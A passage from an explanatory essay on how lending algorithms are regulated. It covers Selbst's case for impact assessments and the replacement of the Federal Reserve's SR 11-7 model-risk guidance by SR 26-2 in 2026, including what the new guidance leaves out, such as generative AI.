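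Someone has to enforce all of this. In a draft of the 2021 article, Selbst doubts that private auditors would solve the problem, because they depend on the companies they assess for business. Canada already requires its government departments to assess their algorithms, but Selbst notes doubts about how often they comply. Selbst also concedes that legislators may get only one chance to regulate, in which case a weak assessment law could take the place of a stronger one. Selbst mainly replies that rules written without the information from assessments would be partly guesswork and would meet more resistance from industry. This is a reasonable argument for starting with assessments where little is known, but it is weaker for lending, which regulators have examined for decades.

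### The end of SR 11-7

When Selbst and Barocas wrote, banks already had official guidance on documenting their models in SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued in 2011. Selbst and Barocas drew on it, although they thought it dealt mostly with validation, meaning tests of whether a model predicts well. Three bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, introduced by the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

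The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still recommends some of what Selbst and Barocas wanted. It advises developers to begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose, and it recommends that validation include documenting the main modelling choices, assumptions, judgements and data. But the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank simply for ignoring it. They can still act if a bank's poor management of its models leads it to break the law or take unsafe risks.

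The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the risks it describes are mostly financial losses and bad business decisions rather than harm to rejected applicants. It excludes simple fixed rules, such as Earnest's former rule of rejecting applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would therefore have to decide for itself how to document the model.
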